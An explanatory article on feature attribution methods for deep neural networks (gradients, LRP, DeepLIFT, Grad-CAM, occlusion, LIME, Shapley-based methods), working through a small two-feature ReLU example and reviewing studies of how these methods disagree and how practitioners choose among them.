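# Why attribution methods for deep networks lack a shared theory, and why Shapley values were adopted

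## What does an attribution method claim to tell us?

An attribution method is a procedure for explaining a single output of a trained machine learning model. It gives each feature of the input a score for how much that feature contributed to the output. Features are the units that make up the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or a patient's blood pressure. Much of the demand for these scores comes from the use of deep neural networks, which compute each output through so many small steps of arithmetic that a person can't understand the output by reading them.

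Researchers have published dozens of attribution methods over the past decade or so without agreeing on what the scores should mean. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) note that the methods give inconsistent scores for the same model and input, and that there is no widely accepted theory or consensus on what a "correct" explanation would be. Many researchers have looked for that theory in the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players, but whether it is suitable depends on what the scores are supposed to tell us.

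### What people want the scores for

Users often suspect that a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two accurate image classifiers on the same public collection of photographs. One was an older design that is not a deep network. Its attribution scores for horse pictures were concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. The other classifier, a deep network, had scores concentrated on the horse and rider. But it used a shortcut for aeroplanes, where its output depended partly on the padding added to make images square. The researchers missed this when they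 inspected the heat maps by eye, and found it only after an algorithm had sorted the maps into clusters.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same kind of fault in a higher-stakes setting. They trained deep networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following several published systems that took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The attribution scores were often high on the small markers that label left and right, whose style differed between the two sources. So the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of disease rose in the image that received the positive image's marker and fell in the other, and they changed more than when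 the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. In both studies, researchers suspected the fault because of the scores, but got firm evidence for it by editing the images.

Banks and insurers also want explanations to satisfy their supervisors. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. International guidance for insurance supervision suggests that an insurer might deploy a complex system only alongside tools such as Shapley values, while recognising the limits of these tools.

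Even the people who use attribution scores find it hard to judge how well the scores serve these purposes. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, and 24 of them had used it. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data and 18 wanted to debug a model. Most found the explanations at least moderately helpful, but 15 said that one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

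### The task

A trained network f maps an input x = (x1, ..., xn) to a single number f(x). If the network has several outputs, such as one for each kind of object in a picture, the user picks one of them, usually the score of the winning class. An attribution is a vector (a1, ..., an) with one score for each input feature. A positive score means the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score means it pushed the output down. A saliency map shows the attribution for an image as a heat map over the pixels.

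*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives a non-image example, in which a small network predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. According to the attribution, one sample's predicted strength is low because it has too little cement and a below-average age, though a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offsets these.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far each feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once someone has specified what the input should be instead. This substitute, called the baseline, is a reference input x′, or a distribution of inputs, that represents a feature being absent. An all-black picture is a common baseline for images, and the average row is often used for tables of data. Given a baseline, an attribution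 method can divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, identify this difference as the target of most methods whose scores are meant to add up.

An attribution differs from the gradient, though the two are easy to confuse. The gradient of f at x gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. It therefore describes f only close to x, whereas the attribution has to account for the whole distance between x′ and x. The two can differ greatly in a modern network because of the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Networks apply ReLU between layers of weighted sums, because without some nonlinear function there, all the layers together would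 be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-feature network to show a problem with using gradients as attributions. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although x is the only feature and must account for the entire change in output from the baseline.

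### A prediction is not the world

All of this is about f, which is a piece of software. Setting an input to a different value can change the output, so inputs cause outputs in that limited sense. As Janzing and colleagues stress, this does not show how the real-world quantities that the inputs represent affect one another.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, show what happens when people forget this. They simulated the customers of a subscription business, so they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. The attributions showed that reporting more bugs raised a customer's predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into bugs made renewal slightly less likely. The link came from how much the customer needed the product, which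 the model had no data on. Customers with a strong need used the product more, ran into and reported more bugs, and renewed anyway. The attribution described the model correctly, but treating it as business advice would have meant adding bugs to increase renewals.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) go further in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose that a disease depends on blood pressure and has nothing to do with age, but that normal blood pressure differs with age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Many popular attribution methods will give age a nonzero score, even though age by itself carries no information about who has the disease. Haufe and colleagues conclude from cases like this that current methods cannot reliably serve the purposes people usually cite for them, including diagnosing faulty models. That conclusion seems too harsh when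 the user can test a suspicion, as with the X-ray markers, but about right when the user relies on the score alone.

An attribution can therefore reasonably aim for faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the network actually computes. Faithfulness is easily confused with how convincing an explanation is, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls plausibility. The paper warns that an explanation can have either quality without the other. A saliency map that traces the outline of a horse is plausible regardless of what the network computes. The map that highlighted an empty-looking corner of the photograph was implausible, but it exposed the source tag.

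### Why nobody can look up the right answer

For a linear model, there is one natural way to assign scores to the features once the baseline is fixed. Suppose a formula predicts the monthly rent of a flat as 300, plus 10 for every square metre, plus 50 for every floor above the ground. A flat of 60 square metres on the fourth floor comes to 1,100, and a baseline flat of 40 square metres on the first floor comes to 750. Of the difference of 350, the area accounts for 10 × 20 = 200 and the floor for 50 × 3 = 150. In general, a linear model f(x) = b + w1x1 + ... + wnxn gives feature i the score wi(xi − x′i), its weight times its change from the baseline, and these scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The scores depend on the baseline, so the area would score zero against another flat of 60 square metres. Several well-known methods disagree on non-linear models, but Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019)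 proved in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* that they all give these scores for a linear model with a baseline of zero.

The linear case is easy because an extra square metre adds 10 to the rent on any floor. There is no such easy answer when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. An example is the function min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output goes from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two ways to divide that 1, one of them their own method and both supported by reasonable axioms. One gives everything to x1, because x1 is the smaller number and sets the output. The other gives each feature a half, which is also reasonable because neither number can raise the minimum while the other is zero. They write that it seems "somewhat subjective"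 to prefer either result.

It is hard to check an attribution method by experiment. A popular test removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. But the output may fall only because an image with missing pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no test they could think of could separate the errors of an attribution method from the errors of the model or the side effects of altering the image.

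Other researchers have built test cases with known correct attributions. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides hand-made networks and derives their correct attributions relative to a chosen baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's importance through interventions on the input and derives the correct attributions from that definition. These benchmarks are good for catching gross mistakes, but they cannot settle what a score ought to mean, because their makers had to choose a meaning before they could derive the correct attributions.

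*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, puts the difficulty down to the fact that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so that researchers fall back on proxies with different assumptions, and the proxies can disagree. That must be a large part of the trouble with a language model. It can't be all of it, because the trouble persists in a network small enough to work through by hand. Here is one, with two features and two ReLUs:

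f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2.5)

The output depends only on the sum 2x1 + x2. It is zero until the sum reaches 1, then rises by the same amount as the sum, and stays at 1.5 once the sum reaches 2.5. Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Each feature is then either present (equal to 1) or absent (equal to 0), which gives four cases.

| Features present | Input | 2x1 + x2 | Output |
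|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Only x1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Only x2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

We know everything about this network, and the amount to divide is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. If we credit each feature with the output it produces alone, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, which leaves 0.5 unassigned. If we instead credit each feature with how much the output drops when only that feature is removed, x1 gets 1.5 and x2 gets 0.5, which adds up to 2, more than the total. The feature x2 contributes nothing if we add it first and 0.5 if we add it after x1. One person might give the disputed 0.5 to x1, because x1 has the larger weight and the output is zero without it. Another might give it to x2, because adding x2 raises the output from 1 to 1.5, and a third might split it.

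## What ideas did the early methods rest on?

Few of the early attribution methods were designed to settle the dispute over that last 0.5. Their designers started with something easy to compute in a neural network, such as a gradient, or an experiment that is easy to run, such as covering part of a picture, and treated the result as a measure of contribution. These starting points give at least six different pairs of scores for the two-feature network.

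### Gradients and their variants

Gradient saliency uses the size of the gradient as the score:

a_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, trace the use of the gradient on image classifiers to Simonyan and colleagues, who approximated the network near a given picture by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, each with its own score, so they gave each pixel the largest of the three scores.

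The intuition is that a feature matters if a small change to it moves the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the pixels with high scores are the ones that need the least change to alter the output the most. This is what someone needs to know to fool a classifier, but, as with the one-feature network, it is a poor guide to how the current output came about. In the two-feature network, both ReLUs are active at (1, 1) and their slopes cancel, 2 − 2 for x1 and 1 − 1 for x2, so the scores are (0, 0) even though the output is 1.5 higher than at the baseline. Researchers call such a network saturated because its output has reached a ceiling and small changes to the input no longer move it.

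In large networks the gradient is also erratic. Samek and colleagues fed an image classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation modify backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing the gradient. Backpropagation starts with a signal of 1 at the output and carries it back through the layers, multiplying it by the weights. All three methods differ in how they treat the signal at a ReLU.

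| Method | The signal passes back through a ReLU if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the ReLU's own input was positive |
| Deconvolution | the signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive |

Zeiler and Fergus designed deconvolution to show which input pattern activates a unit inside an image network, by running the network's operations in reverse. Deconvolution works badly on networks without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. Guided backpropagation was designed to produce clear pictures from networks without these layers too.

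In the two-feature network, the output subtracts the second ReLU, so the signal that reaches it is −1 and both methods discard it. Only the first ReLU remains, with weights of 2 and 1, so both methods give (2, 1). This looks better than (0, 0) only because the calculation drops the half of the network that causes the saturation. Deconvolution would give (2, 1) even at the baseline, where the output is zero. Wang and colleagues note that neither method can identify features that lower the output. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, add that deconvolution gives its pixel values no defined meaning, except that they should form a pattern people can interpret, which is a requirement for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

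### Gradient times input

The next method multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, or by its change from the baseline if the baseline is not zero:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

Its designers first proposed multiplying by the input because it made heat maps sharper. Some of that sharpness may come from the input photograph itself, which *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes as a filter that does not depend on the model.

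Ancona and colleagues give a better reason for multiplying the gradient by the input. Suppose that a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. The gradient is therefore useful for deciding which investment to increase, while gradient times input measures how much each existing investment contributes.

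For a non-linear model, the accounting is only approximate. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the theory behind these methods, describes it as a first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's values elsewhere by assuming that its slope at one point stays constant. The score is therefore how much the output would fall if feature i returned to its baseline and the slope stayed as it is at x. At (1, 1) the slope is zero, so gradient times input also gives (0, 0).

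### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach and colleagues, starts with the output itself instead of a signal of 1. It divides this amount, called relevance, among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the input. Samek and colleagues compare the principle to the laws of electrical circuits, under which all the current that flows into a junction must flow out again. In the version called LRP-ε, unit j receives

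R_j = Σ_k [a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε sign(z_k))] R_k

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, w_jk is its weight into unit k of the next layer, and z_k is the total input to unit k, including its constant term, or bias. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to the input it received from each.

At (1, 1), the first ReLU in the example outputs 2 and the second outputs 0.5, and the network subtracts the second from the first to get 1.5. The first ReLU therefore has a relevance of 2 and the second −0.5. The first received 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from its bias, so its relevance splits into 2, 1 and −1. The second received 2, 1 and −2.5, which add up to 0.5, so its relevance of −0.5 splits into −2, −1 and 2.5. In total, x1 gets 2 − 2 = 0, x2 gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the biases get −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, so the relevance still adds up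 to the network's output even though both features score 0.

Other LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The z⁺ rule ignores negative weights and biases. Under this rule, the first ReLU receives all of the output's 1.5 and splits it 2 to 1, which gives (1, 0.5). The γ rule keeps negative contributions but favors positive ones, and a larger γ favors them more.

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it divides changes from the baseline. The software runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records how far each unit moved. Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the calculation replaces the slope of each ReLU by its average slope between the two runs:

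(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)) / (z − z′)

In the example, the input to the first ReLU goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, an average slope of 2/3. The input to the second goes from −2.5 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, an average slope of 1/6. Subtracting the second slope from the first leaves 1/2. Multiplying this difference by each input's weight gives x1 a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1 and x2 a score of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

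These scores add up to 1.5, as they should, and saturation no longer hides the features. But the method divides the total according to the weights, without using the network's output when only one feature is present. So x2's score doesn't reflect that x2 alone doesn't change the output.

The scores can also fail to add up to the change in output when a network multiplies signals. Ancona and colleagues give the function ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2). With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), its output rises from 0 to 1, but DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. They found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on gated recurrent networks, which contain such products.

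### The attempt to justify LRP

Montavon and colleagues, some of whom designed LRP, wrote that the choice among its rules had been mainly heuristic and lacked a strong theoretical justification. They wanted scores that were never negative and that added up to the output. But they pointed out that two absurd methods also meet these requirements, one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that assigns it all to the first pixel. They concluded that nobody can list every property a meaningful heat map should have, and that the rest would have to come from a mathematical derivation.

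Deep Taylor decomposition also uses Taylor expansions. Suppose that f measures the evidence for a building in a photograph. One could expand f around a root point, an input that resembles the photograph but for which f is zero, such as the same scene with the building blurred. Each pixel's score would be the gradient of f with respect to that pixel at the root point, times the pixel's change from the root point to the photograph. For a whole network, a good root point is slow to find and the search may fail. The method therefore expands the function of each unit separately, around its own root point, and passes the results down the layers.

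Different choices of root point lead to different rules. The nearest root point gives the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to squared weights and is recommended for inputs that can take any real value. A root point restricted to non-negative values gives the z⁺ rule, for inputs that are never negative. If we use z⁺ for the upper layer of the two-feature network, the features score (1.2, 0.3) when the layer below uses w² and (1, 0.5) when it uses z⁺. The network, input and output are the same in both cases, but the scores differ because the choice of rule depends on whether the features could be negative for other inputs.

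Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found a more serious problem. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same piece as the input. They proved that working layer by layer does not relax this requirement. In the two-feature network, the piece around (1, 1) covers every input where 2x1 + x2 is above 2.5. The output is 1.5 everywhere in that piece, so no point in it has output zero. The z⁺ rule gets its scores from a root point at (1/3, 1/3), which is outside the piece.

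They then considered root points that do meet the requirement. If the root point stays fixed while the input moves within a piece, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient times input, the method it was meant to improve on. If the root point moves with the input, its movement affects the scores of the layers below. The theory does not limit that movement, so a suitable choice could justify any explanation.

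Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules break the requirement in practice, using 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights. Every rule produced some root points outside the correct piece. For the γ rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary condition for lying in the same piece. Results from a small, untrained network don't establish how often this happens in real use, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

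LRP may still be useful without the derivation. When Samek and colleagues removed the pixels that LRP ranked highest, the evidence for the correct class fell steadily until it disappeared. But the case for LRP then rests on such tests and on the user's choice of rules. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview by LRP's developers that again makes plausibility the standard, advising users to ask "what kind of explanation is most understandable" to the person receiving it.

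### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose late layers consist of channels. Each channel A_k is a coarse grid of activations that records where in the picture some learned pattern appears. The method averages the gradient of the class score over all the positions in a channel, which gives the channel a single weight α_k, and then adds up the weighted channels:

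map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

An earlier method, CAM, could get the weights only from networks with a particular pooling layer. Grad-CAM gets them from gradients, so it works on more kinds of network.

Grad-CAM rests on the idea that late channels respond to things people recognise, such as parts of objects, so it shows where the channels that favour the class are active. The result is a blurry patch that marks a region but doesn't show what in that region the network used. The final ReLU removes all evidence against the class, and a channel that helps in one part of the picture and hurts in another gets only its average weight. The two-feature network has no grid of positions, so Grad-CAM can't locate anything in it.

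### Removing features

Occlusion measures contribution by experiment. It replaces one feature, or a patch of an image, with its baseline value and records how far the output drops:

a_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals, so it works even on a model that runs on someone else's server. For the two-feature network, the scores are again (1.5, 0.5). They add up to 2 instead of 1.5 because removing either feature removes the disputed 0.5, so occlusion counts it twice. The scores can also add up to too little when one feature can stand in for another. For example, max(x1, x2), the larger of the two inputs, is 1 at (1, 1). It stays at 1 when we remove either feature, so both score zero.

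An occlusion map depends on how much we remove at once. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. On a picture of a handwritten zero, they also compared occlusion of single pixels with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest changed it more. They interpret this to mean that occlusion captures each pixel's effect in isolation, so it can miss pixels that matter only together.

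Occlusion is also slow because the network must run again for every patch. For one image classifier, Samek and colleagues could compute 204 explanations per second with LRP but only 2.4 with occlusion.

### Fitting a simpler model

LIME replaces the network near the input with a simpler model that people can read. The software creates variations of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs. If z_i is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

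Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − w_0 − Σ_i w_i z_i]²

usually with a penalty that keeps the number of features small. The factor π(z) sets how much each variation counts, with more weight for those closer to the original. The fitted weights are the scores.

If the two-feature network's four variations all count equally, the best linear fit without a penalty gives scores of (1.25, 0.25) and misses each output by 0.125. If each absent feature halves a variation's weight, the scores become about (1.33, 0.33). If we leave out the variation where both features are absent, they become (1.5, 0.5), the same as occlusion. If we create variations by nudging the features slightly instead of removing them, the output stays at 1.5 and both scores are zero. Each linear model is the best fit for its own neighbourhood, but the method doesn't determine which neighbourhood is right.

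Deng and colleagues also note that, in practice, the linear model can be a bad approximation of the network, and that running LIME twice can give two different explanations because it samples its variations at random.

### Where the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient times input, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Integrated Gradients agree on linear models with a zero baseline. They agree because the slope of a linear model is the same everywhere, so it makes no difference whether a method uses the slope at the input, an average slope or the drop in output after removing a feature. LRP-ε also gives the same scores, but gradient saliency does not, because it leaves out the feature's value.

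Some of the methods also coincide on certain non-linear networks. Ancona and colleagues proved in 2017 that LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input if ReLUs are the only non-linear functions in the network, apart from the tiny effect of ε. This is because LRP-ε in effect replaces the slope of each non-linear function with its output divided by its input. The slope and this ratio are both 1 for an active ReLU and both 0 for an inactive one. The equivalence also holds in networks with biases, as in the example, provided that the biases can absorb some of the relevance, though Sarpong and Commey state it only for networks without them. It holds for the leaky ReLU too, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so Deng and colleagues go too far in saying that it holds "if and only if" the network uses ReLU.

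For functions that are not zero at zero, the ratio becomes very large when the input is close to zero. One example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful scores on networks that use such functions.

They also proved that LRP-ε is equivalent to DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and all its non-linear functions output zero when their input is zero. Under these conditions, every unit is zero when the network's input is zero, so DeepLIFT's average slope equals LRP's ratio. The two-feature network doesn't meet these conditions because it has biases of −1 and −2.5, and its scores are (0, 0) under LRP-ε and (1, 0.5) under DeepLIFT.

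In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT all agree, but occlusion differs. For ReLU(x1 − x2) at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, the first three methods give (2, −1), which adds up to the output of 1. Occlusion gives (1, −1), because removing x1 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.

Ancona and colleagues also showed that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. We might want the scores of any group of features to add up to the drop in output when we remove that group. In the two-feature network, applying this requirement to each feature alone gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, but removing both features lowers the output by only 1.5. They proved that the methods they studied can meet the requirement for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were. One of their networks, a very shallow one that classified film reviews, did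 behave that way. Each word contributed almost independently of the others, and all the methods agreed.

### Different rationales

Deng and colleagues sort attribution methods into seven families by formula. They separately identify four broad rationales for these formulas: sensitivity to small changes, decomposition of the output into parts, fitting a surrogate model, and intervention on the inputs. The table lists the families with their rationales and the scores for the two-feature network.

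| Family | Rationale | Scores for (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Modified gradient | Local sensitivity | Gradient (0, 0); deconvolution and guided backpropagation (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input, including Grad-CAM | Decomposition | Gradient times input (0, 0) |
| Layer-wise backpropagation | Decomposition | LRP-ε (0, 0); deep Taylor (1, 0.5) or (1.2, 0.3); DeepLIFT (1, 0.5) |
| Perturbation | Intervention | Occlusion (1.5, 0.5) |
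| Influential subset | Intervention | The set {x1} |
| Local surrogate | Surrogate model | LIME (1.25, 0.25) with equal weights |
| Attention | – | Not applicable |

Influential-subset methods search for the smallest set of features whose removal lowers the output the most. In the example, that set is x1 alone, as long as the penalty for each removed feature is below 1.5. Networks such as language models compute weights for how much each part of the input draws on the others, and attention methods combine those weights into scores.

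Deng and colleagues conclude that most of the methods are heuristic and that several of their rationales are weak. Local sensitivity fails under saturation, a first-order expansion can leave a large error, surrogates can fit badly, and the soundness of deep Taylor decomposition is under debate. They also argue that some of the methods must be unfaithful because they disagree, which assumes that there is a single faithful attribution. The two-feature network gives reason to doubt that assumption. Its gradient at (1, 1) is zero, and its output falls by 1.5 without x1 and by 0.5 without x2. All of these measurements are accurate, and the error comes from presenting any one of them as "the contribution" of a feature without saying what was measured.

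Deng and colleagues regard intervention as one of the sounder rationales because it relies on fewer assumptions about the model. That seems right, but intervention does not determine the scores either, because the effect of adding x2 still depends on whether x1 is already present. They prefer methods that average over such contexts to occlusion, which uses only one. Averaging requires weights, though, and the idea of intervening on the inputs does not specify them.

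## How much do the methods disagree, and how do users choose?

A reader can work out why the scores differ in a network with two features, but a data scientist who runs two methods on a loan model sees only two lists of scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often such lists conflict in practice and what people do about it.

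### What counts as disagreement

They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, who all used attribution methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. Different numbers didn't bother them, since all but one said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. One described a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

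Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the top k features, meaning the k features with the largest scores regardless of sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement is the share that both explanations put in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that both include with the same sign.
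- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two compare the order of any set of features the user cares about. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Suppose that two methods explain a loan decision like this:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
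|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | +4 |
| Debt | −3 | +2 |
| Age | +2 | +3 |
| Job | +1 | −1 |

With k = 3, feature agreement is 1, because income, debt and age are the top three in both columns. Sign agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement is 1/3, because debt and age have swapped places. Over all four features, pairwise rank agreement is 5/6 and the rank correlation is 0.8. So the same two explanations can look very similar or quite different, depending on the measure.

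The measures use the size of the scores only to rank features. For the two-feature network, DeepLIFT gave (1, 0.5), occlusion (1.5, 0.5) and LIME (1.25, 0.25). All three methods rank x1 first and give both features positive scores, so the measures would count them as agreeing perfectly, even though they divide the output differently.

### How large the disagreement is

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP resembles LIME but weights the variations of the input so that the fitted scores estimate Shapley values. They tested the methods on six kinds of model and four datasets. Two datasets were tables, one covering 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and the other 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each. The other two consisted of photographs and of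 sentences from news articles.

On the defendant data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed much more. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on at least several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Two random orderings would share 71% of their top five on average, so a high value is weak evidence that the methods agree.

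Disagreement was greater on the news sentences. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict because moving one word to the top of a list shifts every word below it. Disagreement was slightly lower with less strict variants. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored whole regions of the picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units might explain the difference. But they compared different methods at each size, and LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unit size from the effect of similarity between methods.

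Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) found in *Order in the Court* that, for language models, disagreement depends heavily on the network. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of Shapley values on five text datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two explanations put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Excluding comparisons between a method and the approximation built on it, the average τ was 0.43 for a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small version of the transformer networks used in modern language models. So two methods ordered about 71% of word pairs the same way for the recurrent network but only about 55% for DistilBERT, where guessing would give 50%. On one set of film-review sentences, the τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT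 was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

Part of this disagreement may be noise, because Kendall's τ counts every word, including the many neutral words whose scores are near zero and whose order hardly matters. But the recurrent network had the same neutral words, so they can't easily explain why agreement was so much lower for the transformer. Neely and colleagues mention in a 2022 follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, that another group partially reproduced one of their experiments.

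A single method can also give users conflicting results, depending on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark for networks that detect floods in satellite radar images, treats the choice of settings, such as the patch size in occlusion, as a separate source of disagreement.

### How users choose

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions about defendants and said whether the two agreed and, if not, which one they would rely on. In 68% of responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers selected the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict. According to the main text, they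 chose cases with high disagreement, but an appendix describes picking the cases with the highest rank correlation, which would favor agreement.

When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input only 7%. Overall, they declined to choose either explanation in 38% of cases. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

| Reason for choosing a method | Share |
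|---|---|
| Its theory or its paper makes it better | 33% |
| Its explanation matches intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP) suit tables of data | 23% |

Few of these reasons concern whether the explanation describes the network correctly. Of the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP, 36% were that it suits tabular data, 25% that it is more familiar, and only 14% that it is a better algorithm. For Integrated Gradients, 86% of the reasons were about the paper. One participant wrote that it "came after gradients and paper shows improvements". Company employees relied on theory more often than academics (42% versus 25%) and chose KernelSHAP more often (80% versus 60%).

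This suggests that having a theory helped the Shapley-based methods spread, though often indirectly, through a paper's reputation or a colleague's habits. The study may have encouraged participants to give such reasons, because its introductory page said that Integrated Gradients was designed to satisfy two axioms and that KernelSHAP uses Shapley values, but mentioned no theory behind the gradient.

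Choosing a method by intuition is riskier, because users then favor explanations that look plausible. They would have rejected the heat map that showed the classifier was relying on a source tag in the horse photographs.

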